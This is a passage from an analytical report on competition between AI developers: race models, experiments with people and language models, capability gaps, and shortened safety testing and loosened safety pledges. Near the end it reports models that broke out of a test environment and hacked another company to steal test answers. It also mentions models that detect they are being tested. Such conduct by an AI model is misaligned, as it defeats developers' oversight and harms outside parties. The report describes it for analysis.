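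In the table, adding labs makes the race faster and more dangerous, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In Gan's model, though, each new lab brings its own computing power instead of sharing a fixed pool. Gan also tries a version in which each new lab adds its own hazard to the total. Individual labs may then slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises in every case from one lab to five.

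### One lab's restraint, audits and open publication

If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others slow from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe drops to 57%, and this drop is about 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. In general, rivals may speed up slightly in response to a small slowdown if the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps. A voluntary promise by all three to follow the common rule would not hold, because each would gain by breaking it.

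Gan's labs fare worse than the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a high hazard makes restraint possible. One reason is that each lab in Gan's model picks a single research share for the whole period, so it can't offer to stay slow for as long as its rivals do or threaten to speed up if they cheat. The 27% is therefore best read as what a lab achieves by slowing down unconditionally. A lab whose restraint depended on its rivals' behaviour might achieve more.

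In Gan's model, audits that don't limit speed reduce risk, but labs offset part of the benefit by moving faster. The White House accord of September 2026, under which leading companies accepted safety controls and audits, provides for audits of this kind. If audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs would put all their remaining computing into capability research, and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety effort under a common rule, it would be 4%. If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at an unchanged speed, but the labs would accelerate and bring it back up to 66%.

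Gan's model probably exaggerates the response to a larger safety share. Labs that spend 25% on safety and 75% on research have nothing left for serving customers, and they choose this only because the model doesn't count customer payments. A real company would lose its income. Gan also doesn't model how well audits detect problems, so these figures concern only the incentive to speed up.

If the labs published every capability finding immediately, they would slow to the pace set by the common rule. They would all work from the same frontier, so no lab could gain a lead by doing more research. Extra research by one lab would make every lab arrive sooner and raise every lab's hazard in the same proportion. Each lab would therefore weigh speed against danger the way the whole industry would.

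Armstrong and colleagues studied openness that revealed only how capable rivals were, and found it dangerous. In Gan's model, openness also lets labs use their rivals' discoveries. Gan's result requires labs to publish everything immediately, because even a short delay gives the discoverer a head start, and private research restores the competition. Foreign developers could use the findings too. Gan counts only the danger of AI escaping control, so the model leaves out the harm that criminals or hostile states might do with published methods.

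### People in a race game

These models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in a race. Of the 471 participants recruited online, 340 completed it. Each played a company competing against one other. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1.0 step and Unsafe 1.5.

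Unsafe also paid more immediately. It earned 2.4 units against a Safe rival, compared with 1 for Safe, and 2 units against an Unsafe rival, compared with 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then stopped with probability 0.2 after each round, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

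Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The payoffs make a little risk very attractive. In a nine-round race where the maximum risk of losing everything is 90%, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 99 units, even with a 10% chance of losing everything. Choosing Unsafe every round against the same rival would bring only about 12. In the group with a 10% maximum, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 units each, slightly more than two who always choose Safe.

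From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. In a plan registered beforehand, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but participants didn't. The researchers had also predicted in the plan that people's taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, would influence how often they chose Unsafe, but the data didn't support that either. The researchers added the 10% group after early results differed from their model.

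They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was imitation. When a player chose Safe and a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that the player would switch to Unsafe in the next round rose by 80% to 90%. People who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third.

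The finding about falling behind is fragile. It is statistically significant by the usual standard when the analysis accounts for a player's first move (p = 0.048) but not otherwise (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern slightly reverses. The type of regression the researchers registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless overall than others, gives p = 0.057 for the rival's last move and p = 0.064 for position. The paper's title says that falling behind "drives" unsafe development, but Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations from an exploratory analysis.

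A game like this can show whether people copy a rival's risk-taking under rules that everyone understands, but not how strongly companies do so. The players were strangers who couldn't talk to each other and could earn a bonus of at most £5, while a company has staff who may object, customers who may leave, and courts and regulators to answer to. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas in most models of an AI race the greatest danger is harm to others. Every participant had a rival, so researchers would need a comparison group facing the same choices alone to find out whether competition itself makes people less careful.

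### Language models in the same game

Companies increasingly hand decisions to AI agents, and researchers sometimes use language models as stand-ins for people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game and compared the models' first five rounds with those of 340 people. The models included Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but most of the others were small, cheap versions of their makers' main models.

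People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in these rounds. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to that rate, at 54%. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its choices fit the payoffs better than people's did, since people hardly responded to the level of risk.

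Each model's play also varied much less than people's. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play into eleven patterns. The human participants showed all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. A model that matches the human average, as GPT-5.4-nano nearly does, may therefore still play quite differently from people. A group of identical agents would also lack the mixture of cautious and reckless players found among humans.

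Falling behind had no consistent effect. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. The pattern reversed when prompts described the company's executive as a risk-taker, with 50% Unsafe choices when it was last and 63% when it was leading or tied. Unsafe moves help a player get ahead, so the leaders may have been the players who had already taken more risks. Position made almost no difference for GPT-5.4-nano, and adding players didn't steadily increase Unsafe choices in either model.

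It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but reconstructed the current state of the race only 37% of the time and calculated an expected payoff only 17% of the time. Larger models may do better, but a sensible-looking move does not prove that a model has kept track of the race.

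Instructions had the largest effect. Pham and colleagues tested some models with a range of executive descriptions, and switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking raised those models' Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. People's own willingness to take risks had made almost no difference in the same game. The models' scores are therefore a poor guide to how an AI agent would act for a real developer, which would give it different instructions.

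## How close the developers are and what leading is worth

In the race models, danger depends on how far apart the competitors are and how much more the leader gains than everyone else. Researchers can measure the gap between AI companies fairly well. As of late 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level, Google is slightly behind, and the best Chinese model trails by about three months. The gains are harder to measure because no company has yet received the largest reward people expect from leading.

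### The leading closed models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so the index can compare models that took different tests. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 after its release on 9 November, beating the previous best of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

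In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161 in April 2026, a rise of about 1.3 points a month. By this rough measure, Fable 5.2's five-point lead amounted to nearly four months of progress, but it lasted about a week. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the two models as topping the index.

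Google is close behind them. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put its Gemini 4 Argon at 166, three points below GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A separate index in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, with a newer Gemini model about two points below Astra.

Very small gaps between models' scores mean little. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, but another version of Epoch's table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. A three-point gap is more informative. Bogaart and colleagues give a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored three points lower.

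The ranking also depends on the task. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's September model was ahead of Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it in programming. Customers with different needs could therefore disagree about which developer leads and both be right.

All these scores describe released models. A company may be further ahead in private, and outsiders occasionally see signs of it. For example, Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that a research group used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a quantum conjecture from 2008.

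### How often the lead changes

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and according to Epoch AI it stayed at the top of the index for about twelve months. The next-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, was just over three months. Developers have also released new models in quick succession. The table lists the main ones since early 2025.

| Developer | Models, in order of release | Days between releases |
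|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 113, 98, 28, 84, 49 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 87, 75, 111, 73, 70, 42 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5, 5.1, 5.2 | 84, 69 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025 version), 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 4 Argon | 154, 93, 236 |

The gap between a company's releases is typically two to three months. Google's long gap was followed by two releases close together. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists Gemini 4 Neon as released on 18 November, 36 days after Argon. Many of these models are upgrades that may not have needed a new pretraining run, so the table measures how often customers get something better, not how fast a company can build a model from scratch.

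Companies also time their announcements around each other. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) says OpenAI "responded" with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A frontier model takes much longer than two days to build, so OpenAI can at most have chosen the release date in response.

On this schedule, a safety fix that takes three months of training sets a developer back by about one full release, while a filter that takes a week to add causes almost no delay.

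### Open-weight and Chinese models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on a common index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points against 368 for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier.

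By this method, the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. A Chinese company leads in open-weight models. American companies lead with closed models, but their best open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model in October on the cyber version of Epoch's index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 160 points. Among closed models, GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, so Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag at six to seven months. Some scores rest on only a few tests. The lag was also shorter when GLM-5.3 came out, because Barry counts to mid-October, about a month after the US government published an assessment of the model.

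Whether followers are catching up depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag that rose from about three months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months on the institute's cyber tests, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

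Public tests may make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, since developers can train for tests they can see. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Three months is therefore probably the low end of the real gap.

### What a lead earns

The most immediate reward is revenue. Some of it depends on having the best model, but rivals quickly limit what a company can charge. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at a reduced price of $8 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process) and $40 per million output tokens. Eight days later OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price, 20% less than its predecessor had cost. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and scored only three points lower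 on Artificial Analysis' index.

A lead of a few months can still bring a lasting benefit. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead in some areas by training directly on user feedback, and a company with more customers has more of it. The newsletter also expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive automated work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the price of Fable 5.2 is already hard to justify for many tasks. The lasting benefit of a lead is probably largest where customers need the hardest work done and smallest where a less capable model is good enough.

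Leading also attracts investors. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars. A company that is briefly ahead when it goes public could raise more money and buy chips that it would keep after losing the lead.

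The advantage from those chips fades fairly quickly, though. The world's quarterly additions of AI computing capacity are growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a company has to keep raising money to keep its share. Large investors have also hedged. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, points out that Microsoft and Amazon each own big stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. A company can also resist the pressure to go public. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that OpenAI put off its offering this year while it continues its safety efforts.

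The best testimony on hiring comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), who writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of a responsible practice. He asks these recruits to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. If so, a developer can attract staff by being careful as well as by being fast. Amodei adds that this works better for a leading company, but that leading also accelerates the whole field. He has an obvious interest in this account, and he doesn't estimate how many recruits Anthropic would have lost if it had been in second place. Staff can also leave, so a hiring advantage lasts only as long as the company remains attractive to them.

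Government contracts have been small compared with what investors provide. In mid-2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so no developer got a higher ceiling for being ahead of the others. A supplier may keep such work for years once an agency has built systems around its model, but having a good enough model and the agency's trust matters more than a three-month lead.

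The remaining reward is the use of AI to speed up AI research, which could help a developer turn one lead into the next. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a test of models on Epoch's own work, including planning research projects. The best two models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. The models did well at coding and data analysis, but worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. In November, none of six newer models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. So far, the reward seems to be faster engineering, which rivals with similar models also get.

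### Whether the race has a finish line

People who think a small lead could become decisive expect that to change. Suppose one company is three months ahead, and that any company whose model reaches a certain level can do research ten times as fast. In the three months before its rival reaches that level, the leader completes work that would take thirty months at today's pace. The rival then speeds up by the same factor, so it stays three months behind on the calendar, but those three months now contain ten times as much progress.

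On Epoch's index, at 1.3 points a month, a gap of about 4 points would become a gap of 39. That is slightly more than the distance between GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and Fable 5.2. (The scale may not stretch that evenly, so this is only an illustration.)

A rival three months behind will still reach the leader's current capabilities in three months unless something stops it. For the lead to be decisive, the leader must use it to secure something permanent, such as most of the world's chips, control of key markets or a military advantage. The gap would shrink if the rival copied the leader's work and widen if the leader reinvested its profits. Much of the disagreement is about whether three months would be long enough to secure a permanent advantage.

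The best evidence on this side is that progress has sped up. Epoch finds that scores have risen faster since developers began training models to reason at length in late 2024, and Fable 5.2 scored above even the faster trend. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's contribution to research may be speeding up progress, but caution that Fable 5.2's score is one data point. Amodei takes the possibility seriously enough to propose legal limits on the speed of full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves.

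The evidence for ordinary competition covers a longer period. Google was near the top in February 2026, fell behind, and came back to within three points of the top in October, which should be very hard in a race where leads compound. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index about ten weeks after Astra's release, at roughly 15% of the cost per task. Hong and colleagues note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores, which gives followers time to catch up before customers commit to a developer.

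The heads of Microsoft and Amazon have both said they are comfortable letting others lead at the frontier. Siegler doubts that this proves much, since both companies own stakes in the leading developers and are still trying to build frontier models themselves.

This record is good evidence about the present, when people still direct the research, but much weaker evidence about a period in which AI does most of it. If leads begin to compound, the first sign should be that the gap in capability widens while the gap in months stays about the same.

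Another objection is that talk of a decisive prize helps create the race it describes. The American missile rush of the late 1950s showed that a false belief about a rival can have this effect. Interconnects argues that the claim "China will assuredly catch us in AI" spreads because it is simple, and that the long-run gap depends more on economics than ability. It's hard to test how much such stories influence AI companies, which also have customers and investors to satisfy. But a company that doubts there is a decisive prize can still race if it thinks its rivals believe in one.

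### China as a reason not to slow down

For American companies, Chinese competition is first a commercial threat. When Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3 in July, Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Raschka measured the model as 95 days behind at release. Customers can run such models cheaply on their own machines, and Mills lists keeping customers from switching as one reason frontier developers must stay ahead.

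Politicians and executives also cite China when they argue about how fast to develop AI. President Trump has refused to slow AI down, writing "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", and his administration wants to keep America's lead. Amodei favours slower development but rejects a full stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a two-month halt by every American company would use up about two-thirds of a 93-day lead. A lead can also help safety. The defenders who got early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to everyone, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards at least 64% of the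 time. These researchers work for Anthropic, which gains from the comparison, but the defenders did have a head start.

The weak point is the assumption that Chinese developers would keep the same pace if the leaders slowed down. Some followers may learn from the leaders' published methods or train on answers from the leaders' models, so a slower leader would give them less to copy. The United States has also received 72% of the computing capacity added worldwide since 2022, compared with about 10% for China. Amodei argues that slowing self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. Sam Altman of OpenAI has written that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

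Competition with China can't explain why American developers hurry by days or weeks. The best Chinese model is about three months behind, while OpenAI caught up with Anthropic in roughly one week in November. If an American developer delays a release by a month for more testing, another American developer will usually overtake it long before a Chinese one does.

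## What competition does to safety testing and written commitments

When a rival can catch up within days, an extra week of testing can erase a developer's lead. People who have worked at OpenAI say the company shortened safety tests to meet its launch dates. Several developers have also loosened written promises that would have obliged them to stop at dangerous levels of capability. The evidence about promises is better because anyone can compare the old wording with the new, while most of what outsiders know about test periods comes from unnamed staff.

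### One week for GPT-4o

The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The year before, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously, and it had set up a preparedness team to look for catastrophic risks. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply the team's new procedure. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that, according to three people familiar with the matter, safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The testers fitted everything into one week, and one of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

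A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the tests took a single week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. The team had held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

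Both sides therefore agree that the tests took a week but disagree about whether that was enough. Even the dismayed employees expected GPT-4o to pass, so this case isn't evidence that OpenAI released a dangerous model. But the fallback depended on testers noticing a problem within that week, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results, had been warned that it would have little time to analyse them.

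It's less clear that competition was the cause. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May, one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests it had Google in mind when choosing the date. But the Post's sources described a deadline set by OpenAI's leaders, and the timing alone doesn't prove that they set it because of Google.

### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times, which spoke to eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported a much larger change. According to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing, while testers of the new o3 model had only days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes one current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

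The sources also complained about what OpenAI tested. The company had committed to training special versions of its models to find out how much help a determined user could extract for something like a biological weapon. The sources said it had done this only with older, less capable models. Testers also often worked on checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model saved before training ends. A former technical employee called this bad practice because the public receives a different version.

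OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that automated tests now make the work faster. That is plausible for standard question sets, which a computer can run overnight, but less so for testing by human experts, who need time to learn what a new model can do.

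The comparison between months and days is also inexact, because it sets GPT-4's whole six-month test period against the few days that some individual testers had with o3. Swan notes in *Safety Versus Profits* that the evaluator METR had three weeks with an earlier checkpoint of o3. METR called this a short time and warned that more thorough work would probably reveal further capabilities.

Cutting six months to one week is a reduction of about 96%, while cutting it to METR's three weeks is a reduction of about 88%. Neither figure measures how much less testing OpenAI did. The precise percentages that circulate online for how far competition has "compressed" safety timelines warrant caution because they come from summaries that cite no underlying measurement.

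The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition, saying OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester gave a slightly different reason: "there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". Customer demand would put some of the same pressure on a company with no competitors.

### How long outside testers get

No public dataset seems to track test periods across several companies and years. The nearest substitute is information about outside evaluators' access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviewed what companies and testers had published and found that outsiders still tend to get days rather than weeks. Access ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. OpenAI is not the only company to give short access. In 2025, Anthropic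 gave the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, less than a week each with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, repair faulty ones and run them again. Rushed evaluators are more likely to miss a dangerous capability, though haste can also lead them to overstate a danger. More time doesn't fix every weakness in testing, since some models detect that they are being tested. Charnock and colleagues point out that longer evaluations take up a developer's staff time and can interfere with its release schedule. Developers find these disruptions harder to accept in a close race.

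The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published more recent survey answers in its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Two companies answered a question about the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before release, and both chose "more than two weeks". OpenAI also told the institute that outsiders had finished their tests only after many of its own teams were using the model. Earlier outside testing would also have covered that internal use.

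Safety testing is limited by testers' capacity as well as by developers' haste. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.5, but METR chose not to evaluate it directly, partly because it lacked capacity and partly because the two organizations were already working on a longer assessment. Even if a developer gave every tester three months, there might not be enough qualified people to do the testing.

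### Late and missing system cards

The delay between a model's release and its system card is easier to check because both dates are public. The clearest cases are from the first half of 2025 and that summer.

| Model | Release | Safety documentation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | System card 23 days later |
| xAI Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | Still none after more than four months |
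| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Still none after 15 days; a card followed later in April |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Still none after 8 days; a card followed in late August |

Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". When Fortune (2025) checked on 9 April, a week after first getting that answer, Google had still not published it. The company regarded the release as a preview and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), planned one detailed report for each model family once the family became generally available. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a card because it wasn't "cutting edge". xAI didn't answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether Grok 4 had a card.

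Google and OpenAI both relied on how they classified the release. A preview can reach very many users, and a model that isn't the company's best may still be able to do harm. Google made a similar distinction in 2026. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and hadn't mentioned them in the summary of the model card. It also said that its last "new" flagship under its safety framework was the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. The changes may well have been harmless, but the company decides for itself when a model is new enough to need a full report.

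When a card is late, customers and researchers must decide whether to trust a model before they can read its test results, even if the developer ran every test on time. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) counted 1,493 evaluations that developers had reported on their own models, 87% of them at release and 13% afterwards. The later reports tended to be more comprehensive, but the paper notes that a model may already be in wide use by the time they appear.

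Competition gives a company a reason to launch a model before its safety documentation is ready, but it can't be the only reason companies do so. Anthropic faced the same rivals in 2025 and published its system cards along with its models. xAI's record probably has more to do with how little it had invested in safety. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence in 2026 that the company had a meaningful safety team. In September 2026, OpenAI set out its safety assessment of GPT-6 Astra two days before release, though the market was at least as competitive as the year before.

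### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety frameworks provide more direct evidence about competition because they mention it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

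OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that a careless rival raises the danger for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If any user can get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a refusal by another company's model prevents less harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared, and some accounts made it sound worse than it is. The clause lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards under certain conditions, but not waive them. Swan, however, writes that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one.

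However, the conditions protect less than they seem to. If OpenAI's filters stopped 99% of dangerous requests and a rival released an equally capable model with filters that stopped 60%, OpenAI could go down to 61% and still be "more protective" than the rival. The requirement that overall risk not rise meaningfully is stronger, but it becomes easier to meet as other developers become more careless, because relaxing safeguards adds less risk when dangerous help is already easier to get elsewhere.

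The same revision changed OpenAI's rule for releases. It had previously said it would release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. Under the new rule, it may release a model with "High" capability if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is less of a retreat than it looks from the labels, since both rules apply to the model together with its safeguards. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying that society has to deal with that risk more broadly. Neither change has an obvious connection to rivals.

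Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed the company to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic revised that commitment in February 2026. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the new version, in which Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The company argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

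That condition makes the promise depend on the gaps between developers, which are now very small. Anthropic's lead in November lasted about a week, and if a lead like that doesn't count as significant, the promise will seldom apply. Anthropic delayed training its next model that same month, so it has still slowed down by choice under a weaker written rule, but outsiders can no longer count on it to do so.

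Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before the protections were ready. Google has since written that whether it adopts some protections may depend on whether other developers do, because these protections do society little good unless every developer at that level applies them. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index judge that Google has in effect voided its earlier commitment to pause. They find that Meta has backslid too, and one of them writes that for all the developers "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

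Competition is plainly at least part of the cause here. A monopolist might also abandon a promise to stop once stopping became expensive, but it would have no reason to make the promise conditional on rivals. The clauses also resemble the theory in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can sustain restraint by making it conditional on each other's conduct. But those firms promise to slow down when their rivals do, whereas these clauses mostly specify when a company may stop being careful.

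Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, blames AI companies for the competitive pressure they face. He told Axios that they created the race themselves by stalling regulation for years, when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

### A threshold that began to bind

Developers give up nothing by promising to stop while the danger is remote. OpenAI's pledge to "halt further development" at its "Critical" level became relevant in July 2026, when two of its models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports that several experts thought the models had already reached the Critical level.

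OpenAI didn't say whether it agreed, and announced a review with outside advisers. To count as Critical, a model must find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, conceded that the flaws in this attack might not qualify, but he still thought the models met the definition on a plain reading.

Johnson and OpenAI had already disagreed in February, when safety experts said that GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model rated High for cybersecurity, lacked the required protections against a model working against its developer's intentions. OpenAI answered that these protections applied only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown that it could. The models in the July attack reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI would find it much harder to make that argument again.

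OpenAI's next steps were more cautious. On 7 August it delayed the release of Astra to strengthen its security (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the model might be Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating on 1 September and set out stronger safeguards. The model came out on 3 September, about four weeks after the first announcement.

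Whether this honoured the pledge depends on how one reads the pledge. Delaying a release is a milder step than halting development, but the pledge lets development resume once OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, which a company could do quickly. OpenAI also accepted a substantial computing overhead for its new monitoring, which Constantin (2026) puts at about 20% in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

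The same article reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as the company had said in 2025 it expected to do before any model reached the Critical level. A company that edits its rules just as they start to constrain it knows best what is practical, but it also has the strongest motive to loosen them.

### Promises of computing power and staff

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024, about half a dozen people familiar with the work told Fortune (2024) that the team had never received this allocation. By then both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff to other parts of the company.

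The promise was smaller than it sounded, because "to date" limited it to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would be only 2.5% of the total three years later. That makes the reported failure to provide it more striking, though OpenAI hasn't published an account of how it divided its chips that would show whether it kept the promise.

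Leike wrote when he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, an engineer who had resigned that February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates. Both complaints fit the theory that competition for customers crowds out precautions.

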